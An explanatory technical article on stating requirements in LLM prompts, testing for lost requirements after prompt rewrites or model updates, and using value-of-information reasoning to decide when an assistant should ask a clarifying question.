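| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.713 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.917 |
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.897 |
| B and C | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | **0.930** |
| A, B and C | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.910 |

The three remaining prompts omit B and score below 0.73. Stating C raises its own rate by 10 points and lowers the rates of A and B by a total of 6, so it is worth stating. Stating A also lowers the other two rates by a total of 6 points, but it doesn't raise A's own rate. In general, if stating a requirement lowers the rate of each other requirement by c, a requirement on a list of n belongs in the prompt when stating it raises its own rate by more than c(n − 1).

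Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of c. When the number of stated requirements rose from 1 to 19, GPT-4o fell 13.7 points, or about 0.8 per added requirement, and Llama fell about 1.1 per added requirement. With 20 requirements, stating one would then be worthwhile only if it raised that requirement's own rate by roughly 14 points for GPT-4o and 20 for Llama. These thresholds assume that stating any requirement does equal harm, but the harm varies because particular pairs of requirements conflict.

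Because of those conflicts, a developer can't simply rank the requirements by gain and would have to test combinations. Testing all of them on 30 inputs would take more than 600 million verdicts. Yang and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimization, which relies on the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Their algorithm, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, works as follows:

1. Test a few combinations, often chosen at random.
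2. Sort them by score and divide them into a small group of the best and a group with the rest.
3. For each requirement, estimate how often the prompts in each group state it.
4. Generate new combinations that resemble the best group, and test the one that is most typical of that group relative to the rest.
5. Add the result to the record and repeat until the budget runs out.

If 80% of the best prompts state the visa requirement but only 40% of the rest do, the algorithm will favour new prompts that state it. Its basic form estimates these frequencies separately for each requirement, so it may not detect that two requirements cause problems only when they appear together.

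Yang and colleagues allowed only nine prompts per search, which is very little evidence for deciding which of 19 or 20 requirements to state. The search left out 52.8% of requirements on average, close to the half that coin tosses would omit. But it left out 77.0% of format requirements, which models often meet by default. When the researchers repeated the search with different training inputs for the code task, the sets of stated requirements had an average overlap of 0.754, where 1 means identical sets. Two random halves of the list would have an overlap of about 0.33. This suggests that the search found a real pattern, unless both runs happened to test the same combinations. Comparing its results with the best of nine random subsets would show how much the algorithm adds.

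### Four optimizers compared

The comparison started from 60 prompts, 20 for each task, that each stated 19 requirements. Llama 3.3 70B answered under the original prompts and under the versions from four optimizers:

- OpenAI's tool rewrites a prompt without running it.
- COPRO, from the open-source library DSPy, tries new wordings and keeps the best. A judge model guides it by scoring from 1 to 10 how well the outputs follow the prompt.
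- COPRO-R is Yang and colleagues' version of COPRO, which uses the average satisfaction rate of all 20 requirements in place of the judge's score.
- The Bayesian search keeps the wording and chooses which requirements to state.

The last three could each try nine prompts on 30 training inputs. The table gives average satisfaction rates on separate test inputs, with the reported spread.

| Prompt | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average length in tokens |
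|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% ± 2.1 | 80.3% ± 2.4 | 83.5% ± 2.6 | 315 |
| OpenAI's tool | 77.4% ± 4.9 | 79.8% ± 6.6 | 84.5% ± 3.1 | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4% ± 5.3 | 78.5% ± 3.3 | 86.8% ± 4.1 | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% ± 4.9 | 81.1% ± 2.2 | 91.3% ± 3.5 | 279 |
| Bayesian search | 77.3% ± 2.5 | 81.0% ± 4.0 | 92.2% ± 2.8 | 168 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian search 3.8. Yang and colleagues say the Bayesian search also cut tokens by 41% to 45%, although their figures for individual tasks range from 43% to 51%.

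The gains varied widely between tasks. On travel advice, COPRO-R gained 0.8 points and the Bayesian search 0.7, both well within the reported spread, so the experiment doesn't show that either method improves a travel assistant. The Bayesian search's 1.9-point gain on code explanations is also within the spread. Most of its average gain comes from product descriptions, where it gained 8.7 points. The requirements for that task include several on format and length, which may be why leaving some out worked so well.

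COPRO-R's advantage over COPRO also depends on the budget, because checking every requirement separately costs more than asking for one overall score. When Yang and colleagues let COPRO run for 60 rounds on the code task, so that both methods cost about $5 per run, COPRO finished only 0.2 points behind COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long. The comparison doesn't include other well-known optimizers, such as GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad.

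COPRO-R mostly reorders the list and merges related requirements, but it sometimes drops one. In a published example for code explanations, it turned 19 requirements into 14 instructions with headings, and the satisfaction rate rose from 75.4% to 86.7%. It also dropped the rule against describing components that aren't in the code. The model may follow that rule by default, but a developer who saw only the higher average would not know that the rule was missing from the prompt.

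Yang and colleagues also tried the methods on a longer task, in which an agent built websites from a prompt with 25 requirements taken from a programmers' forum. COPRO-R raised the score from 44.1% to 53.5%. The Bayesian search reached 47.4% with 71.9% fewer tokens, while OpenAI's tool reached 50.4% with a prompt more than twice as long as the original. They tested only one prompt and reported no spread in the scores, but choosing a subset of the requirements again shortened the prompt more than it improved the output.

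### The case against leaving requirements out on purpose

When a developer leaves a requirement out of the prompt, whether the model meets it depends on that model's default behaviour. The search above chose subsets for Llama 3.3 70B, and another model may need different requirements stated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection is largely model-dependent. They recommend keeping the complete list outside the prompt, running validators for every requirement in the background, and selecting again when the model changes. Leaving requirements out therefore shortens the prompt but doesn't reduce the testing. The withholding experiment also showed that, even with the same model, editing another line of the prompt can change how often the model meets an omitted requirement.

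The score also gives every requirement equal weight, so a search will sacrifice visa advice for a slightly larger gain in friendly tone. Conditional requirements are especially likely to be dropped, because the validators count them as met whenever they don't apply. If visa rules matter for 10% of questions, stating the requirement can raise its measured rate by at most 10 points. That is below the rough threshold of 14 for GPT-4o, so the search could omit the visa line even if the model never mentioned visas without it. Yang and colleagues' figures imply that the search left out nearly half of the conditional requirements. A developer can score each requirement only where it applies, and can also give the important ones more weight or fix their switches at 1.

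Stating a requirement in the prompt also makes it visible to people who edit the prompt later. A colleague who sees a line about visas in the travel assistant's prompt will think before deleting it. If the line was left out because the model used to mention visas without being told to, the requirement is recorded only in the separate list.

Omitting requirements also helps less as models get better at following long lists. If stating a requirement lowered compliance with each of the others by only 0.1 points, the threshold for a list of 20 would fall from 14 points to about 2, and most requirements that the model sometimes misses would be worth stating. For a current model and a list of a few dozen content requirements, it seems reasonable to state everything important and omit a requirement only when a test shows that omitting it helps. Omission makes more sense for a small model, or for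 harmless preferences that the model already satisfies.

Developers can take some requirements out of the prompt without relying on the model's default behavior. For example, a script can remove Markdown symbols from a product description after any model has written it. *AGENTIF* suggests dividing a task into parts with shorter instructions. A travel assistant could write the itinerary in one call and add visa and weather warnings in another, but the developer would then have to check that the second call doesn't change the itinerary.

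## Checking for lost requirements after the prompt or the model changes

When a developer edits a prompt or the provider changes the model, the outputs may stop meeting some requirements, including ones that nobody stated. In either case, the developer can check for this by keeping the full list of requirements and a fixed set of inputs, running the inputs before and after the change, and applying the same validators to both sets of outputs.

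The comparison has to go input by input. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, count a new violation when the old output met a requirement and the new one does not, and a repair when the reverse happens. They then calculate

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / number of test items

Suppose a developer rewrites the travel assistant's prompt and checks the visa requirement on 100 questions about foreign trips.

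| | Mentions visas after the change | Omits them after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned visas before | 66 | 14 |
| Omitted them before | 4 | 16 |

The satisfaction rate falls from 80% to 70%, a net regression of 10 points. A sign test shows whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 18 questions whose verdict changed. If the new prompt made no difference, each of them would be as likely to be a repair as a new violation, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

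p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2^18 = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 18. The same net regression can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on how many verdicts changed. Ten new violations and no repairs give p = 0.002, while 30 new violations and 20 repairs give p = 0.20.

A developer with 20 requirements has to run 20 of these tests. At the 5% level, about one of them will raise a false alarm if nothing has changed, so a single result of p = 0.03 is weak evidence. The developer can divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. A split of 16 to 2 would fall below that threshold, but 14 to 4 would not. The developer can also retest the flagged requirement on new questions, since a false alarm will rarely repeat.

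### Telling a real change from noise

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) show in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* that average accuracy can barely change even when many individual answers do. They had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks. On a set of 49 legal questions, GPT-4o mini got one fewer right after the revision, because nine answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of changed items churn, and in five of their nine comparisons it was at least five times the net change.

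Churn also includes ordinary variation, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A developer can measure this by running the old prompt twice and comparing the verdicts. When Han and Kim did this, at most 0.7% of items had new violations of any one requirement. Their model gave short answers at its least random setting, so a travel assistant that writes whole itineraries will probably vary more.

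The sign test remains valid despite this variation, because a question with the same chance of passing before and after the change is as likely to flip from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The result for any single question, however, is unreliable. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites earlier measurements on small open-weight models, in which one run per question missed 42% of the questions that had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. One run of 100 questions can therefore show that visa advice has become rarer overall, but a developer needs repeated runs to conclude that it has become less likely in answers to the question about Japan.

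The optimizer also must not have access to the test examples. When Mitra and Mahmud gave it those examples as feedback, accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the examples were withheld. Even without access to the test examples, prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to select them and only 5.2 points on unseen ones.

### What optimizers do to requirements outside the score

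A prompt optimizer raises whatever score the developer gives it, and that score usually doesn't measure some requirements in the prompt. Han and Kim tested what happens to the unmeasured requirements. They fixed their hypotheses, definitions and statistical tests before the main runs so they could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards. They recorded the plan in their own code repository, which is a weaker safeguard than an external registry.

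The study covered three prompt optimizers. GEPA has a model reflect on transcripts of the task and propose changes to the prompt. TextGrad revises the prompt using written criticism of the outputs. MIPROv2 proposes instructions and uses trial runs to find which ones score well. Claude Haiku 4.5 performed the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the new prompts.

Two of the three tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and SQuAD 2.0, which asks about a given passage. The initial prompt for both stated that the model should:

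- return only a JSON object, a structured format that programs can read
- keep the answer to 20 words
- reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the context did not contain the answer.

For HotpotQA, answers also had to cite paragraphs that appeared in the context. The optimizers' score counted only correct answers. The third task, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required length. Programs checked every requirement across 33,089 outputs.

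All three optimizers did harm by the measures Han and Kim had set in advance. On HotpotQA, valid citations fell by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points, while the share of correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points. But violations of the citation, length and "unanswerable" requirements rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause.

The cause was a limit of 200 tokens per response. The new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many responses reached the limit before the object appeared. Under the study's rules, a response with no readable object counted as violating every content requirement that applied to it. Such responses accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. Han and Kim then reran the prompts on HotpotQA with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

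| | Token limit | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Responses without a readable answer | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations (points) | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

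With the higher limit, the optimized prompts produced slightly fewer invalid citations than the initial prompt. Net regression on the length and "unanswerable" requirements was at most 0.5 points. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, but it is more convincing than most after-the-fact explanations because they changed only the limit and the effect disappeared. A developer who sees several requirements fail together should first look for outputs that broke off early or that the program could not read.

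With the higher limit, the format problem remained. The initial prompt's outputs were also rarely pure JSON, but usually because the model put code fences around the object, which a program can easily strip. After optimization, the main fault was reasoning before the object, which appeared in 38.9% of responses with GEPA's prompts, 62.2% with MIPROv2's and 25.7% with TextGrad's, compared with 2.7% with the initial prompt. An application that expects only JSON would fail on all of these responses.

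In the original runs, the pass-or-fail format check showed a large improvement because the initial prompt failed it on over 90% of outputs and the optimized prompts failed it less often. A validator that also recorded how each output failed would have shown the new problem.

Reading the optimized prompts would not have revealed the problem either, because in 61 of 63 cases they still contained the requirement's key phrase. Han and Kim only searched for that phrase, so they could have missed wording elsewhere that weakened the requirement.

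### The gap in the evidence on unstated requirements

All the requirements in this study were in the initial prompt, so the optimizer and the answering model could both read them, even though the score didn't measure them. Unstated requirements lack this protection. If the travel assistant mentions visas only by default, an optimizer that rewards friendly answers has no information that the reminders matter, and the prompt has no instruction to keep them.

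There is little direct evidence on this case. The withholding experiment showed that default behaviour varies with the rest of the prompt, but the researchers rotated requirements by design and did not use an optimizer. The comparison of four optimizers in the previous section used prompts that stated 19 of the 20 requirements, so it provides little evidence about unstated ones. Someone could fill the gap by repeating Han and Kim's study with some requirements deleted from the initial prompt but still checked.

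The result on stated requirements is narrow too. Only one model performed the tasks, and each run could call it at most 500 times, far fewer than in the optimizers' original papers. Han and Kim estimate that their main comparison could have missed a net regression smaller than about 15 points. All the serious losses came from HotpotQA. On SQuAD 2.0, the optimized prompts improved compliance with the "unanswerable" requirement by 2.0 to 5.7 points, and on IFEval the score hardly changed because the initial prompt already reached 90.8%.

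### Rejecting prompts that break a requirement

One safeguard is a gate, a rule that rejects a prompt if it worsens compliance with any requirement. Han and Kim tried two simple gates, and neither met their target of halving new violations while losing at most one point of accuracy.

The first gate tested the best candidates after optimization and accepted one only if it showed no net regression on any unscored requirement. In all nine HotpotQA runs, it rejected every optimized prompt and returned the initial one, so the entire accuracy gain was lost. Most of the violations came from the 200-token limit, so the gate rejected prompts that a higher limit would have fixed. The rule was also too strict for the amount of data. With 150 to 200 items, the gate could reject a candidate over one changed verdict, and in three runs the initial prompt failed when the researchers tested it against its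 own earlier results.

During optimization, the second gate gave a score of zero to any output that violated a requirement and sent the optimizer a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA outputs that were pure JSON rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but the share of correct answers fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, pure JSON rose from 63.6% to 78.4%, and correct answers fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six runs on the two question-answering tasks. Han and Kim did not establish why it kept that prompt, which scored close to zero under this rule because its outputs had code fences.

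These results are evidence against rules this crude, but not against gates in general. A more useful gate would reject a candidate only for a loss that is both larger than the variation between two runs of the old prompt and serious for the application. It would also help to first fix anything that makes the old prompt fail nearly every time, such as the code fences.

### Repeated rewriting can erase detail

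Han and Kim's optimizers kept almost all of the requirements' wording, but they started with a short prompt and tried no more than ten versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe what can happen when a model rewrites a long text many times. The agent they studied kept a growing set of notes on how to use applications such as email and file storage, and a model rewrote the notes in full after each task.

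At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They also describe a slower "brevity bias", in which repeated optimization produces short, generic instructions that omit details specific to the field.

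The collapse is a single case from one method, and the researchers use it to motivate their own system. They measured task accuracy, not whether requirements were kept, so the case doesn't show which kinds of instruction disappear first. Still, the loss came in one step and earlier versions showed no sign of it, which is a good reason to check a prompt after every rewrite. Han and Kim's finding that the wording survives may not apply to long prompts that a model has rewritten dozens of times.

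Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to stop rewriting the whole text. Their system stores each instruction as a separate item with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so the other items stay unchanged. A developer can store requirements the same way, so that a program can report that item 12, the visa reminder, is missing from the new version. The system also removes items that are similar in meaning. A developer should review those removals, because a general rule and its exception can look like duplicates.

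### When the provider updates the model

Changing the model can affect whether it meets requirements, even if the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues tested this with three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three versions of Llama 3 70B. For each combination of prompt and requirement, they compared how often the different versions satisfied the requirement.

Most rates improved or changed by less than one point, but 22.9% got worse. When the prompt did not state the requirement, 5.9% of rates fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions or other outputs that readers could skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. The versions' names differed only in the date, so a developer could easily have taken this for a minor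 update.

The 22.9% probably includes a lot of noise. With 100 test inputs, a fall of two points means only two verdicts changed. The figures for falls of more than 20 points are more reliable, because chance would rarely produce a change that large. Yang and colleagues suggest that updates improve instruction-following, which protects stated requirements, while also changing default behaviour. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately. Losses in unstated requirements are harder to notice, because someone who compares the new outputs with the prompt will find nothing wrong.

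Xu and Wu provide newer evidence, but only for stated requirements. Between 30 July and 13 August 2026, they ran 900 benchmark items 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes. The table shows the results for IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with output constraints that a program can verify.

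| Update | Change in average score | Prompts reliably better | Prompts reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

So even an update that raised the average made about one prompt in twelve reliably worse. These shares would probably be lower in an ordinary application, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong.

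The drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under IFBench's loose scoring, which ignores some surface formatting. As in the optimizer study, the size of the loss depends on whether a person or a program reads the output. An extra line at the top of an answer may not bother a person but may cause a program to reject it. A developer can run both kinds of check to see whether a change affected the content or only the form.

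### Rewriting the prompt for a new model

If an update breaks some requirements, the developer can adapt the prompt. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio did this for its search application, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. The company's prompts were written for GPT-4-32k and passed all of its tests on that model. The same prompts passed 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

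Many of the failures involved things the old model had done without being told. When a user asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 no longer sorted the results by date. It also tended to select only the columns the question mentioned, leaving out others the user needed. Tripathi and colleagues quote OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, which warns that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred" and that the model follows existing instructions more closely.

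A model that reads instructions more literally will follow stated requirements better and guess fewer unstated ones, which matches Yang and colleagues' results. But the warning concerns one model from 2025, and not all models are becoming more literal. In the withholding experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed more requirements than the other two models.

The old Tursio prompt for extracting search filters had three short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format and what to return when there were no filters, and added the rule "Infer implicit columns". With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The developers had revised the prompts until the tests passed, so this result was almost guaranteed and doesn't show how the prompts handle other questions. Tripathi and colleagues recognize this limit and built a further set of 110 questions from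 customers' workloads, including deliberately hard ones in which the user leaves part of the query implicit.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report a different result at Verint, whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service's model, Claude 3 Haiku, was approaching retirement. The researchers compared replacements using the old prompt, then tried to improve that prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite by hand, with Amazon's own optimization tool and with MIPROv2. None of the new prompts was clearly better. The MIPROv2 prompts raised correctness on the company's own questions by 7 to 8 points but not on HotpotQA, and they made the model reply "I don't know" more often.

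The two companies' results don't conflict. Verint's prompt already told the model to answer only from the sources it was given and to follow specific formatting rules, so it may have left less to the model's default behaviour than Tursio's did. It seems sensible to run the old prompt on the new model first, then change only what fails.

Changes to a prompt should also preserve what worked. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats moving a prompt to a new model as a search for the prompt that works best on that model while staying close to the old one, because revisions driven only by errors can quickly overwrite instructions the old prompt depended on.

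### How a weak validator hides a loss

Before comparing models, Casey and colleagues tested their validators, five automatic measures, against the grades that three people working together gave a sample of 146 outputs. On the company's own questions, the best measure passed 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. The correctness score from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, passed 76.2% of correct answers and 68.8% of wrong ones.

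These errors shrink any real change. If a validator passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones, and a is the true satisfaction rate, then

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

A true change of Δ therefore appears as (t − f) × Δ. A real fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of about 5 points with the best measure and less than 1 point with the RAGAS score. Casey and colleagues correct for this with a Bayesian analysis that estimates the true difference and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is considerable because the sample contained few wrong answers. The best measure could plausibly pass anywhere from 19% to 58% of wrong answers.

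The correction also assumes that the validator makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's outputs as on the outputs that people graded. A new model may fail in new ways, so grading some of its outputs by hand is also worthwhile. Simple requirements need less of this work. To check style, Casey and colleagues searched the answers for phrases the company did not want, such as "according to". They found that switching on the reasoning mode of one candidate, Qwen3-32B, raised the share of answers with such phrases from 2.1% to 7.5%.

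### Running the comparison while the old model still exists

The before-and-after comparison needs outputs from the old model, and a developer can't produce them once the provider has shut it down. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines public code changes on GitHub that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services, 13% of the changes were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Replacing the OpenAI service also required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

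Few of these developers seem to have checked for lost requirements. Only 8% of the changes involved the prompt, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that developers repeat after each change. These figures are rough, because developers may test without mentioning it and many of the changes Kim collected were not real migrations. But even if the true share of developers who tested were several times higher, most applications would have moved to a new model without a systematic comparison.

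A developer who saves outputs before a change can compare them with the new ones afterward. But a model used to judge the outputs can also be retired, and its replacement may be stricter or more lenient. The developer can have the new judge grade both sets, so that a change of judge does not look like a change in the application. Fixing the application to a dated version of a model prevents silent updates but only postpones the migration, because providers retire dated versions as well.

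### Checking for changes that nobody announced

Providers sometimes change a service without changing the model's name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's report on three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests. They propose that developers write down a threshold for each kind of risk and block any update that misses one. Their example for a coding assistant requires a 95% pass rate on complex database code, valid formatting in every output and no security violations.

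Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another, but Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to set them well. Even a threshold of zero violations leaves uncertainty, because 100 outputs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. In their trial, Chishti and colleagues ran each of 25 prompts three to five times through Claude's website. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but with so few runs, the difference could equally be ordinary variation.

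Developers also have to decide when to test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of test cases after any change to the model, the prompt template or the way the application retrieves documents. But a change that nobody announced won't trigger those tests. *PRISM* (2026), a system for customer-service chatbots, runs its full set of tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system drafts a corrected prompt for a person to review.

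Testing twenty requirements daily at the 5% significance level would produce about 30 false alarms a month even if nothing had changed, and each unnecessary correction to the prompt could break something else. A developer can wait until a failure appears on two consecutive days before acting on it, and can test the most serious requirements on more inputs.

A frozen set also becomes less representative as users ask new kinds of questions. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on both a frozen set and a fresh one. It also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the new version produces a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This measure needs no list of requirements, so it could reveal a change that nobody thought to check for. But it would miss the lost visa reminder, because the assistant would still answer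 the question.

Yang and colleagues recommend running validators for the full list of requirements in the background, so that the developer can reconsider which ones to state when the model changes. If GPT-4o stops writing skimmable text by default, the developer can add a line asking for it, then run the whole comparison again to check whether the new line made the model miss other requirements.

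### Predicting which answers will get worse

A developer who could predict which requests a new model will get wrong could send only those to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested several warning signs on five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). The signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text.

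No single sign worked best everywhere. Confidence was the most useful for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the old and new models helped more often with code and harder mathematics. When Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, they fixed some errors but also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

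The method is also impractical for most applications that use commercial models, because it requires internal probabilities that many providers don't release and the old model must remain available. Sheng and Lu studied questions with one correct answer, but a model can be entirely confident in a travel itinerary that fails to mention a required visa.

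## Deciding whether to ask, state an assumption or go ahead

Some requirements can't go into a developer's prompt because they differ from one user to the next. The developer of a travel assistant doesn't know which passport a traveller holds or who is coming along, so the model has to handle these gaps during the conversation. It can ask, state an assumption and continue, or go ahead silently. Decision theory can help compare these options if someone can put rough numbers on them.

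### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user asks for a week in Portugal without saying whether children are coming. From earlier requests, the developer estimates that 70% of such groups are adults only. A suitable itinerary is worth 10 to the user, an unsuitable one is worth 2, and a question costs the user 1 in time and patience. If the assistant plans for adults, the expected value is

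0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

If the assistant asks first, the user gets a suitable itinerary either way, worth 10 points, minus 1 for having to answer a question. That leaves 9, so asking is better. If 90% of groups were adults only, planning for adults would yield 9.2 on average and asking would still yield 9, so the assistant should go ahead without asking.

The benefit of knowing the answer, before subtracting the cost of the question, is the expected value of perfect information:

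EVPI = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown fact, a is the action, U is the value of the result, E is the average over the possible facts, and max selects the best action. The first term is the expected value if the assistant learns the fact before acting, and the second is the highest expected value it can get without knowing the fact. In the example, EVPI is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, which exceeds the cost of 1.

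With two possibilities, EVPI equals (1 − p)(R − W), where p is the probability of the likelier one, R is the value of a right answer and W is the value of a wrong one. If a question costs c, the assistant should ask when

p < 1 − c / (R − W) = 1 − 1/8 = 0.875

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. If the assistant would suggest the same itinerary for adults and for families, R equals W and asking gains nothing, even at p = 0.5. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Permission matters because an agent may be sure that a user wants to pay an overdue ticket and still need approval to spend the money.

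The formula also assumes that the user knows the answer. If users know it only a share q of the time, and the assistant otherwise falls back on its guess, the benefit drops to q × 2.4, so the question is worth asking only if q is above about 42%. For the shop owner in Liu and colleagues' example, who didn't know about the risk of double charges, q was zero.

*Value of Information* (2026) turns the rule into a procedure for agents. The agent samples several guesses about what the user wants, then has a language model estimate how the user would answer each yes-or-no or multiple-choice question if a given guess were right. It uses these estimates to calculate how much each question would improve its decision, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if none is positive.

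People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human conversation with the same quantity, called "expected regret". In the model, a speaker is more likely to ask when the best available action has higher expected regret.

### Letting the user correct a stated assumption

The assistant could also write the adults-only itinerary and add, "I've assumed that no children are coming." A user with children can then object, at a cost of 1.5 for reading the unsuitable plan and waiting for another. If d is the probability that the user notices and corrects a wrong assumption, the expected value is

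0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × [d × (10 − 1.5) + (1 − d) × 2] = 7.6 + 1.95d

| Option | 70% adults only | 90% adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead silently | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 |
| State the assumption, user always notices an error | 9.55 | 9.85 |
| State the assumption, user notices half the time | 8.58 | 9.53 |

Correcting a wrong assumption is more of a burden than answering a question, but only the 30% of users with children have to do it, while every user would have to answer the question. With this split, stating the assumption is better than asking if users are attentive enough to catch at least 72% of wrong assumptions. Below that, the assistant should ask.

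*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between acting and asking a question. When the agent estimates an action's value, it includes the reward it expects from acting again after the user corrects it, so it treats a first attempt as another way to get information. A language model proposes several actions and questions, and the agent compares the best action with the best question.

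In this calculation, stating the assumption is always better than going ahead silently, because the extra sentence has no downside. In practice, a reply with eight stated assumptions takes time to read, and users may skip the one that matters. Assumptions that few users would dispute, such as a preference for clean hotels, aren't worth mentioning.

### What the calculation leaves out

In most applications nobody knows the probabilities, and some mistakes about them do more harm than others. Suppose the assistant believes that 90% of groups are adults only when the true figure is 70%. It goes ahead and earns 7.6, which is 1.4 less than it would have earned by asking. If it believes the figure is 70% when it is really 90%, it asks when it should have gone ahead and loses only 0.2. With these numbers, the loss from overconfidence is seven times the loss from excess doubt. A developer can improve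 the estimates by using past conversations to count how many travellers turned out to have children and how many wrong assumptions users corrected.

The values are also hard to measure. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this difficulty in its test by turning each decision into an optimization problem, so that a program can calculate how much worse the plan is when a fact stays hidden. The test also includes control cases, called "twins", in which the hidden fact doesn't change the plan, so asking about it would be pointless. There is no such formula for planning a holiday, and a traveller with an hour to spare will mind a question less than someone at an airport.

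A more serious gap is that the rule covers only possibilities that someone has thought of. If the model doesn't consider whether the traveller needs a visa, the calculation leaves that question out, and the model can still be very confident about everything it did consider. An agent that generates its own guesses about the user can miss the same possibility in all of them. The list of requirements from earlier in the process helps because the developer can mark those that depend on facts about the user and tell the model to check for those facts.

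When an action is irreversible, a wrong guess can do more harm, and stating the assumption afterwards doesn't help because the user can no longer correct it. If the assistant guesses wrong and buys a non-refundable ticket, for example, the result may be worth −50 instead of 2. Asking is then better unless the guess is at least 98.3% likely to be right. At 99%, the assistant would still buy the ticket under this rule, which means about 100 wrong tickets for every 10,000 users. A developer may reasonably require approval for every purchase, even when buying without asking has the higher average value.

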